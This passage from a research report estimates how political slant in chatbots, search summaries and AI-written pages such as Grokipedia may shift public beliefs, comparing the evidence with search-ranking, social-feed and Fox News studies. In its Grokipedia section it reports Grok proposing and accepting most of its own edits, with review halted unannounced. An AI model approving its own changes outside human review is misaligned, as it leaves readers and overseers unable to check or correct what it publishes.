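| Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
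| Newly published English pages | mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| English sites that consist mostly of model-written text | January to July 2026 | at least 20.9% | He and Govindan |

New pages have a higher share of model-written text than the whole web because the web still contains decades of older text. The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams used the same archive and one of the same detectors, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for model-written text that the detectors miss, and the two teams may have drawn the line between edited and human text differently. Until somebody reconciles the two results, the safest estimate for English pages is between 10% and 33%. The figure for dated pages is also uncertain, because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center, where Bestvater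 and colleagues work.

Model-written text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 27.5% for the least connected sites and 11.6% for the most connected. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on the sites of American government bodies and universities. Search engines tend to favour well-connected sites, which should limit how often people come across model-written text.

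The shares in news, encyclopedias and science seem to be lower, although the estimates are older. An audit by Russell and colleagues, cited by Visokay and colleagues, detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. Brooks and colleagues flagged about 5% of the English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. Kobak and colleagues estimated that models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, based on a sudden rise in words that models favour, such as "delves".

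None of these studies measured whether the text leans left or right. Dolezal and colleagues came closest by testing variety, tone and accuracy. AI-written pages resembled one another more than other pages did, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053, and were much more positive in tone. The researchers did not find that false statements became more common as the share of AI text rose. They also found that pages were more alike in months with more AI text, but this is weaker evidence than the direct comparison between AI-written and other pages, because two trends that both rise over three years will correlate even if neither causes the other.

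### Model-written pages in chatbots' citations

In 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify in the results consisted mostly of model-written text. For about two thirds of the questions, at least one such site appeared in the first 20 results. People looking for instructions may see more of these sites than people looking for political news.

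The best evidence on chatbots comes from *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026). The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary web interfaces. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could read 19,154 of them, and a detector labelled about 16% of those AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%.

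The detector flagged 11% of all cited pages on politics, counting those the researchers couldn't read in the total. If they could read the same proportion of pages on every topic, it flagged about 15% of the political pages they could read. The true share of AI-generated pages may be higher, because in a test on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, the detector missed 31%, assuming all the articles were AI-generated.

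A model-written page can still be a good source. Some of the flagged pages were on a government archive of medical research, where the researchers may have used a model only to polish their English. But 28 of the flagged pages came from factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool. When a chatbot cites such a page, one AI system is using another's answer as evidence. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages and found none that said AI had helped to write them, so readers would seldom know.

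The weighting formula from the section on retrieval gives a rough idea of how much this could amplify a slant. As before, *m* is the model's stance without documents and *w* is its weight. Let *h* be the average stance of human-written pages. Suppose that a share *f* of the retrieved pages is model-written and, as a worst case, that the same model wrote all of them with the same stance, *a*, as its final answers. Then

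*a* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × [(1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *a*]

Solving for *a* shows that, after any number of rounds, the total weight of the model's own stance is

*w* / (1 − (1 − *w*) × *f*)

With *w* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.15, this weight is 0.3 / 0.895, or about 0.34, so the loop adds only about four percentage points to the weight of the model's own stance. If half of the retrieved pages were model-written, the weight would be 0.46, and at 90% it would be 0.81. Human-written pages limit the loop's effect as long as they make up most of what the model retrieves. They may not on subjects that few outlets cover.

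### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk presented it as a corrective to Wikipedia's alleged left-wing bias. It has since grown from about 885,000 articles to more than six million. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the initial articles with Wikipedia's. About 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very similar to the Wikipedia versions. Grok had rewritten the others more freely, especially those on politicians and controversial topics.

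Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. Grok also suggests changes itself, and by early 2026 it was submitting more than three quarters of all suggestions and accepting about two thirds of its own, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions on edits for more than three months after late April. The page on SpaceX, for instance, did not mention the company's June stock market flotation. Editing had resumed by October, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

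At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but they were less reliable on average.

| Measure at launch | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles that cite at least one site they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
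| Citations of sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 in outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The comparisons in the first three rows use Wikipedia's rules to judge Grokipedia, and one of the researchers works part-time for a Wikimedia company. But the outside ratings in the last row support the same conclusion. Longer articles are also more likely to include a bad source, which exaggerates the difference in the third row. Grokipedia has since changed considerably. In one set of articles about politicians, the average length fell from about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the second.

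Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ in political slant mainly on political and cultural subjects. A comparison of nearly 18,000 article pairs found that both draw mostly on left-leaning news outlets, but Grokipedia cited more right-leaning outlets than Wikipedia did on religion, history, literature and art (Trinity College Dublin, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*, 2026).

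*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. A classifier estimated from each sentence how likely its author was to support conservatives or liberals. For 89% of 572 Republicans, the Grokipedia biography read as more conservative than the Wikipedia one. The same was true for only 53% of 590 Democrats, and their average shift was close to zero. The average shift was also negligible across all 98,013 matched biographies, most of which were not about American politicians.

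For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos related the shift to voting records, on a scale that runs from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative):

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party, but their equation suggests that it also shifts politicians to the right overall. A politician at the midpoint of the scale moves right by 0.067, and only those more liberal than about −0.30 move left. The classifier also can't distinguish between endorsing a politician's views and describing them. For example, Wikipedia says only that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description is fair, but it was enough for the classifier to rate the author as almost certainly a supporter of conservatives.

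Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, avoided this problem by asking four models directly about the neutrality of each encyclopedia's articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, found Grokipedia less neutral, though the gap was smallest for Grok. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties and was less favourable to socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. The instructions defined neutrality in terms similar to Wikipedia's policy, but 86% of the ratings stayed the same in a smaller test without the definition.

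This is consistent with the finding that Grok, like other models, is to the left of American voters on survey questions, because an encyclopedia can be to the right of Wikipedia and still to the left of the electorate. xAI may also give Grok different instructions for writing articles than for chatting, and it has not explained the article instructions in any detail.

Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia. By March 2026 the marketing firm Ahrefs had counted roughly 356,000 citations across AI products, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, DiResta and Robertson report. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. In an earlier Ahrefs count, Grokipedia appeared in about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 Copilot answers but only two Perplexity answers, according to Storyboard18. Grok's slant can therefore reach people who use a competitor's product, but so far it rarely does.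 The citation counts don't show how much of an answer came from Grokipedia, or whether the cited article was one of the many that closely follow Wikipedia.

### Model collapse and the value of human text

Much of the early concern about the slow loop focused on model collapse, the decline of models that learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a small language model on its own output over several rounds. Rare material disappears first, because any finite sample of a model's output leaves out some unlikely text, and the next model cannot learn what is missing. Over time the models' output drifted further from the original human text and became more garbled.

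The damage was greatest when model-written text replaced all of the human text, which is not how the web works. Keeping 10% of the original text made the decline much milder. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed why it helps to add new text to the old instead of replacing it. Suppose that the first round of fitting a simple linear model adds an expected squared error of *e*. If each round replaces the previous data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* × *e*, which grows without limit. If each round adds to the previous data, the error is

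*e* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds 1.64 × *e*. By round *n*, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its mistakes have less and less influence.

Collapse in the original sense is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep using human text. But a model that avoids collapse can still pick up a slant from model-written pages, and these experiments did not measure slant. A developer could test for this by training two models on the same web archive, one without the model-written pages, and comparing their answers to political questions. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news suggests that the pages could have an effect if they consistently favour one side.

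### Do several models hold up better than one?

If collapse happens because a model keeps relearning its own mistakes, a group of different models might correct one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. All the models in a group began as copies of the same pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among them and fine-tuned each model on its own part. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted unseen Wikipedia text.

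A single model did best at first because it had all the human text to learn from. Its predictions then got worse quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Four models did best on average over all ten rounds, for both OPT and GPT-2. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and with a larger version of OPT it reached 16, the most that Hodel and West tried. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with human text in each round improved the results, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models.

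The result of four models is not a recommendation for the AI industry, partly because it is based on how well models predict Wikipedia rather than on how wide a range of claims they give readers. Adding models also meant that each one trained on less of the deteriorating text, which protects it even if the models learn nothing from one another. Hodel and West acknowledge this effect, but their additional checks suggest that it cannot explain the whole difference. They think a model also benefits from text by other models that learned different parts of the subject.

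Counting companies would overstate the variety in the real market. Hodel and West measure variety with the Hill-Shannon formula from the previous section. If three models wrote 70%, 20% and 10% of the text, they would count as 2.2 models, or fewer if they tended to make the same mistakes.

### When people stop looking beyond the centre

People, unlike AI models, can choose what to learn from, and Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models that choice. It treats knowledge as a distribution with common ideas at the centre and rare ones in the tails. People can learn by traditional means, which draw on the whole distribution, or use a cheaper AI system that returns only material from around the centre. The public's picture of the world comes from what everyone has recently learned, so it becomes narrower than reality if too many people choose the AI system.

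Suppose, as a simplification, that knowledge follows a bell curve and an AI system returns only material within one standard deviation of the centre, excluding the other 32%. If half of all learning goes through the system, material from the tails falls from 32% of what people learn to 16%. This happens even though all the material is still in libraries, and each person may have made a sensible choice to save time by using the system.

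In Peterson's default simulation, making AI content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. But public knowledge doesn't always narrow. Finding rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, which gives people who notice this a reason to return to traditional sources. They prevent most of the damage if the discount is small and they quickly learn what rare knowledge is worth. The damage is greater if they are slow to notice, or if a new generation mistakes the narrowed range of knowledge for all there is to know.

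The 2.3 applies to the simulation and is not a forecast for any real public. Peterson also assumes that AI systems offer only the centre of the distribution, but Wright and colleagues found that search can make their claims more varied. In politics, the tails contain conspiracy theories as well as neglected truths, so a narrower range could sometimes make people better informed. The model is most convincing when rare material is accurate but takes effort to find, such as the safety records behind the train drivers' complaint.

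### The lock-in hypothesis

Peterson's model follows what people take from AI systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also covers how those systems learn from people. Models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and later learn them again from users who have become more confident in them. Qiu and colleagues suggest this cycle could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the variety of views.

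The mechanism depends on people mistaking a repetition of their own beliefs for new evidence. Suppose that 100 people independently estimate the drivers' average pay, each with a typical error of 10%, and everyone learns the average from a model. Since independent errors tend to cancel out, the average has a typical error of only 1%, and people are right to adopt it. If the model then averages their new beliefs, it will get the same number. Anyone who takes this as confirmation becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. If the original estimates shared a bias, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer.

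Qiu and colleagues produced a loss of diversity in simulations where language models stood in for people. They also analysed real conversations with OpenAI's models and found that the variety of ideas fell suddenly, and stayed lower, after new versions came out. This is the only evidence for the hypothesis from actual use, and it has other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks. A change in the model's own style would also explain a sudden drop at least as well as a cycle of learning and relearning, which should build up gradually. Even if people discussed a narrower range of ideas with the chatbot, their beliefs may have remained as varied as before.

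## Estimating the effect on collective beliefs

No study has measured how far the slants of foundation models have moved a whole population's beliefs. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so researchers can't easily find a comparable population that doesn't use them. The effect may well be too small for ordinary polls to detect, since a survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

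We can still make a rough estimate by multiplying the share of people who get slanted answers by the effect of each answer and by how long the effect lasts. Surveys and experiments supply some of these numbers, and the rest are guesses. Research on search engines, social media feeds and cable television helps us judge whether the result is believable.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

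*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults surveyed between 12 and 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterms, said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares this with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the difference to how the questions were asked.

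Question wording could easily account for a gap that large. Van Green's figure covers only current use of chatbots for one election. A question about any AI tool, or about any past use, would also count someone who asked about a polling place once in the spring. The answer options matter too. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely, so including the rare users raises the total to 25%. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that roughly 56% never use chatbots to learn about politics. That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally, which is close to the Carter Center's figure.

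The 8% is therefore best understood as current use and the 40% as any use at all. The share who planned to seek political information from chatbots fell between the two, at 15% of registered voters in May, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

Most of these people want facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere. Only 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, which is about 3% of all U.S. adults. Records of actual conversations show a similar pattern. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University. He found that between 5 and 18% of the queries in his collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political, and that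 requests for facts greatly outnumbered requests for judgments.

Regular use is about as common outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people in the countries it covers use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. The growth came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. According to Press Gazette, use for news is not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

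Far more people encounter AI through search engines. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a 2025 survey in which 65% of Americans said they came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked whether people actually read these summaries, and 60% said they did at least on occasion. Another 10% weren't sure. Neither figure is specific to politics, and Google showed an AI overview for only 7.5% of the political queries that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested.

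### Search rankings

The best-known evidence that an information system can sway voters is Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015). They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants said which candidate they preferred, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and then stated their preference again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring the opponent first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

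That number is the relative increase in the number of people who prefer the favoured candidate. If 50 of 100 undecided voters preferred the candidate beforehand, a 20% increase means that 60 did afterwards, a net change of ten in a hundred. Damião and colleagues cite this research as showing a shift among up to 20% of undecided voters, which could suggest a change twice as large. Undecided voters are also a minority of the electorate. If they make up a tenth of it and all use the biased search engine, a net change of ten in a hundred among them is one voter in a hundred overall.

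The effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory. The American participants were choosing between candidates in an Australian election, and most knew almost nothing about them. They had no advertisements, friends or party loyalties to counter the influence of the rankings, which were as one-sided as the researchers could make them. The researchers also questioned them again immediately after the search. The effect was smaller in India, where participants were voters in a real campaign.

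Search rankings affect which pages people see, but people also choose which ones to open. In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to record the results Americans saw and the pages they visited in 2018 and 2020. The news people visited was more partisan than the news Google had shown them. On familiar political subjects, users' own preferences seem to determine much of what they open.

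### Social media feeds

Social media researchers distinguish amplification, a change in how many people see something, from a change in what those people believe. People debating slant often confuse the two.

Twitter produced unusually clear evidence of amplification by keeping a random group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, to compare them with users whose feed was arranged by an algorithm. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) used this experiment to study posts by legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, it increased the reach of Liberal posts by 43% and Conservative posts by 167%. These are large differences in salience, but the study did not measure users' opinions.

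During the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics ran experiments to test whether changing people's feeds changed their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. The change considerably altered what they saw. On Facebook, for example, the amount of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Yet there was no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no change in any of the eight attitudes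 they had planned to measure.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election, partly to reduce misinformation. So for part of the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic one that had less misinformation than usual. This weakens the experiments as evidence about the ordinary feed, but it doesn't explain why people who saw very different material ended up with the same attitudes.

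A newer experiment did find a change in opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on several current issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their policy priorities also moved about five percentage points towards those of Republicans, but their party identification did not change. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

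This asymmetry may help reconcile the two sets of results. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers switched it off. The Facebook and Instagram experiments took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, so they could not have detected any lasting effect it had already had on whom those people followed and what they thought. By the same reasoning, a study that took chatbots away from regular users for a few weeks and found no change would not show that chatbots had never influenced them.

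### Fox News

The evidence covering the longest period comes from television. The cable channel Fox News launched in October 1996 and reached different American towns at different times, mostly for reasons to do with local cable companies. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had received the channel. Since most residents didn't watch it, the effect on viewers must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded 3 to 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending mainly on how the audience was measured.

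Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used a different natural experiment, the numbering of cable channels. People watch a channel slightly more if it has a low number on their cable system, and the numbers have little to do with local politics. From this they estimated that Fox News added about half a percentage point to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.6 points in 2004 and 6.3 points in 2008. The later figures depend on a more elaborate model than the first, but they suggest that a slanted source can shift the vote by several points once it has a large and regular audience.

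Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers learned different facts and moderated some of their views, but most of the change had faded two months later, when they had largely gone back to Fox. Whether the change lasted seems to have depended on whether they kept watching CNN.

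A Fox viewer might watch for hours every week, and the channel's slant was consistent, whereas most chatbot users ask about politics only occasionally and usually get a neutral answer. The early Fox estimate of about half a percentage point is therefore a useful reference for chatbots, and any estimate well above it needs a good explanation.

### A written answer and a list of links

None of these systems wrote its own account of events. A search engine or a feed decides which items come first, but the reader sees several headlines, usually with the outlets' names, and chooses among them. If our commuter gets ten links about the train strike, the rail company's press release may be first and the union's statement fourth, but the commuter can still see that the union made a statement. A chatbot that draws on the same ten pages may combine them into one paragraph that leaves out the union's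 argument, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

This could make a written answer more influential than a ranking with the same slant, because readers no longer choose which of the selected sources to read. But a chatbot can present both sides in its first paragraph, while someone who opens only one link may read only one side. Chatbot users can also question the answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, asking follow-up questions was the most common way of using chatbots for news, at 42% of users.

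Readers may check the sources more often than publishers fear. Across 27 countries, more than four in ten people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original news. That is only 4% of all respondents, compared with 19% who click through from search engines, but just 9% use chatbots for news at all. People who click through from chatbots are also more likely to do so to verify the news than those who click through from search or social media. These are self-reports, and people may remember their habits as better than they are.

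Epstein and Robertson's 20% figure should therefore not go into an estimate for chatbots. It measures what happens when undecided people pick from pages that openly favour one candidate, and a chatbot's default answer is a different kind of text.

### The formula

A simple formula for the average change in a population's beliefs is

average shift = reach × share of relevant exposures × effect per exposure × persistence

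Reach is the share of adults who ask a chatbot at least one political question in a typical week. For simplicity, we assume that each of them asks exactly one. This is plausible for regular users, because at Nagler's rates someone who sends 20 queries a week would ask between one and four political ones.

An exposure is relevant if the answer resembles those in the experiment that measured the effect. The effect of a slanted historical summary, for example, doesn't apply to a question about voting hours. The worked cases below assume that one political answer in five is relevant. No survey gives this number, so it is a guess based on the findings that most political questions ask for facts and that most answers in the replayed ChatGPT conversations were neutral.

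The persistence factor accounts for repeated exposure. As with a single reader, effects that accumulate weekly approach *e* / (1 − *d*), where *e* is the effect of one relevant answer and *d* is the share of that effect that remains a week later. The factor is therefore 1 / (1 − *d*).

The only available evidence on *d* comes from the steered conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues, where about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect fades at a constant rate, the weekly *d* is about 0.81. Rounding this to 0.8 gives a factor of 5.

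### A null case

Unsteered conversations may have no effect on beliefs about the familiar policies that Aldahoul and colleagues tested. If so, the average shift across the public is also zero, whether 8% or 80% of people use chatbots and however long effects last.

But their estimate of −0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two, also allows an effect of up to 1.8 points in the direction of the model's slant. With 8% reach, one relevant answer in five and a *d* of 0.8, the largest shift is

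0.08 × 0.2 × 1.8 × 5 = 0.14 percentage points

With 40% reach, it is 0.72 points. Under these assumptions, the experiment therefore rules out a large effect on familiar policies, but not one as large as Fox News had in its first four years.

### A case with a small effect

Suppose instead that each relevant answer has the effect of the default summaries in Shu, Karell and colleagues' experiment, 0.10 points to the left on a five-point scale. A week of use by 8% of the public then shifts the average by

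0.08 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.0016 points

before any accumulation, and use by 40% shifts it by 0.008. The table shows what happens as *d* rises. The last two columns convert the shifts into the number of people in every hundred who would change their answer to a yes-or-no question. They assume that opinions follow a bell curve centred on the dividing line, with the standard deviation of about 0.71 points that Shu and colleagues' results imply.

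| Share remaining after a week (*d*) | Persistence factor | Shift in points, 8% reach | Shift in points, 40% reach | Changed answers per 100, 8% reach | Changed answers per 100, 40% reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0032 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.016 | 0.080 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.032 | 0.160 | 1.8 | 8.9 |

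With a *d* of 0.8, the estimate ranges from about 0.5 to just over 2 people per hundred. The lower figure is more realistic. The formula assumes a political question every week, which fits the 8% who were currently using chatbots for election information much better than the 40%, many of whom may have asked only once or twice. The upper figure is also several times the early Fox News effect, even though people consult chatbots far less.

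The bottom row implies that the average regular user ends up 0.40 points further left than they would otherwise be. This is hard to believe, because in Shu and colleagues' experiment, readers of deliberately liberal summaries differed from readers of deliberately conservative ones by only 0.31 points. Later exposures presumably add less than the first, so a constant *d* overstates the total when effects last a long time. The shift also builds more slowly when *d* is higher. Ten weeks of use produce 89% of the eventual shift with a *d* of 0.8, but only 40% with a *d* of 0.95.

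The same method gives a surprising result for search summaries. Suppose that the 60% of adults who read them make one political search a week, that an overview appears 7.5% of the time, and that the other numbers stay the same with *d* at 0.8. The average shift is

0.60 × 0.075 × 0.2 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.0045 points

This is about half the shift from chatbots at 8% reach, although more than seven times as many people read the summaries. If Google showed an overview for every political search, the shift would be 0.06 points, larger than in either chatbot case with the same *d*. The rule for when to show an overview could therefore matter more than a large increase in chatbot use. But an overview probably influences readers less than the full summaries in the experiment did, because many readers take in only a sentence or two.

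### What people would otherwise have read

An estimate of a chatbot's effect on beliefs has to subtract what would have happened without the chatbot. Shu and colleagues' figure of 0.10 already includes this subtraction for readers who would otherwise have read Wikipedia, but it is wrong for nearly everyone else.

Suppose that a left-leaning newspaper's account of the same event would have moved a reader 0.08 points to the left relative to Wikipedia's. Switching from that newspaper to the chatbot then moves the reader only 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 points, while switching from a right-leaning newspaper with an equally strong slant moves the reader 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 points. Although the chatbot's text is the same in both cases, the table's shift for 40% reach and a *d* of 0.8 would fall from 0.040 to 0.008 if it replaced the left-leaning newspaper and rise to 0.072 if it replaced the right-leaning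 one.

Which case is more common depends on who switches and what they give up, and nobody has good figures for either. Since hardly anyone calls AI their main source of news, most answers probably add to other news rather than replace it. If so, the effect should be measured against reading nothing more about the subject, and it could be larger or smaller than 0.10.

Chatbots are likely to displace some other news sources as habits change. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of people who use chatbots for news said they do so because it is faster than the alternatives. If chatbots mainly replace partisan websites and talk radio, a mildly slanted model could leave the public better informed and less one-sided.

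### Why the effects may cancel or fade

The formula multiplies averages, which is accurate only if people who use chatbots for politics are as easy to influence as everyone else, and they may not be. According to the Reuters Institute, 16% of people on the far left and 15% of those on the far right use chatbots for news weekly, compared with 10% overall, and use is also well above average among people extremely interested in news. Such people tend to have firm opinions and plenty of other information, so the true average shift is probably smaller than the product. Age could have the opposite effect, because weekly use is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest, and younger people may have less settled views.

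Trust has a similar effect on the estimate. Only 20% of the public trusts news from AI chatbots, compared with 44% of users. As use spreads to people who are now sceptical, reach will rise, but the effect per answer may fall. Multiplying today's effect per answer by future reach would then overestimate the total effect.

Opposite slants can cancel out on average, but a model with few users only partly offsets the slant of a popular one. Suppose that ChatGPT leans left on some question and Grok leans right by the same amount. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 8% use Grok. If each product's users ask the same number of political questions per person, the net slant is (44 − 8) / (44 + 8), or 69% of ChatGPT's. Similarly, Damião and colleagues' audit found that Google leaned towards Republican voters' issues in 2024, and an opposite slant on a search engine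 with few users would barely change what the public sees.

Opposite slants can leave the public more divided even when they cancel out on average, and personalization can have the same effect. A slant that different companies' models share doesn't cancel out.

Other sources probably do the most to offset a chatbot's slant. Most people also hear about national issues from television, friends and social media, often with opposite slants, and they keep hearing from these sources after the chatbot session ends. This may be one reason that most media effects fade. It is also why *d* could be much lower for a question about abortion than for one about a water board.

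### Close elections and unfamiliar subjects

A small average shift can decide a close election. If 0.45% of voters switch sides, the margin changes by 0.9 percentage points, which was roughly Donald Trump's margin in Wisconsin in 2024. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so a shift many times smaller than any in the table could have changed the result.

This argument needs care, however, because the table describes opinions on unfamiliar subjects, and a presidential vote is among the most familiar subjects in politics. Even steered models moved support for Harris or Trump only slightly in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and an ordinary answer would presumably have a much smaller effect. A shift also changes the result only if the race is close and the shift favours the side that would otherwise have lost. Almost any influence, including the weather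 on election day, can be decisive in an election like Florida's, so being decisive there is not evidence of a large effect.

The case is stronger for contests that few people follow, such as local offices, judges and ballot measures. Voters who look up a school board candidate may have no party label to guide them and no source other than the answer they get. Suppose that a fifth of voters (an invented figure) ask a chatbot about a ballot measure in the week before the vote, and that the emphasis of its answers moves five in every hundred of them from one side to the other. The five is roughly what Shu and colleagues' effect implies when opinion is evenly divided. Each side's share of the vote then changes by 0.20 × 5 = 1 percentage point, and the gap between them changes by 2 points. The effect has no time to accumulate, but it also has hardly any time to fade.

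The direction of such effects is hard to predict because answers about little-known candidates depend mostly on which pages the search finds. Across thousands of local races, the effects may favour different parties and leave no national pattern, yet still change some results.

### The inputs that matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the reach, the share of relevant answers or the effect per answer doubles the result. But the inputs differ in how uncertain they are. The two estimates of reach differ by a factor of five, mostly because of how they count people who rarely ask. Better surveys could resolve this difference cheaply. The share of relevant answers is a guess that could be several times too high or too low, but companies could measure it from conversation records they already have.

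The effect per answer matters most because it is the only one of these numbers that may be zero. If ordinary answers don't change people's beliefs, the other numbers are irrelevant.

If they do, persistence determines whether the total is negligible or politically important. The factor 1 / (1 − *d*) rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising *d* from 0 to 0.5 doubles the result, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.95. So when *d* is high enough for the total to matter, a small error in measuring how fast effects fade produces a large error in the total.

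A more precise estimate of the effect per answer would require a much bigger experiment. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so cutting the two-point margin in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment to half a point would require 16 times as many people, or about 24,000. The Facebook experiments of 2020 were that large, and Meta's cooperation made them possible. OpenAI or Google could run an experiment of that size on a small fraction of their users, assigning them models with different default slants or none, if the participants agreed and outside researchers controlled the analysis.
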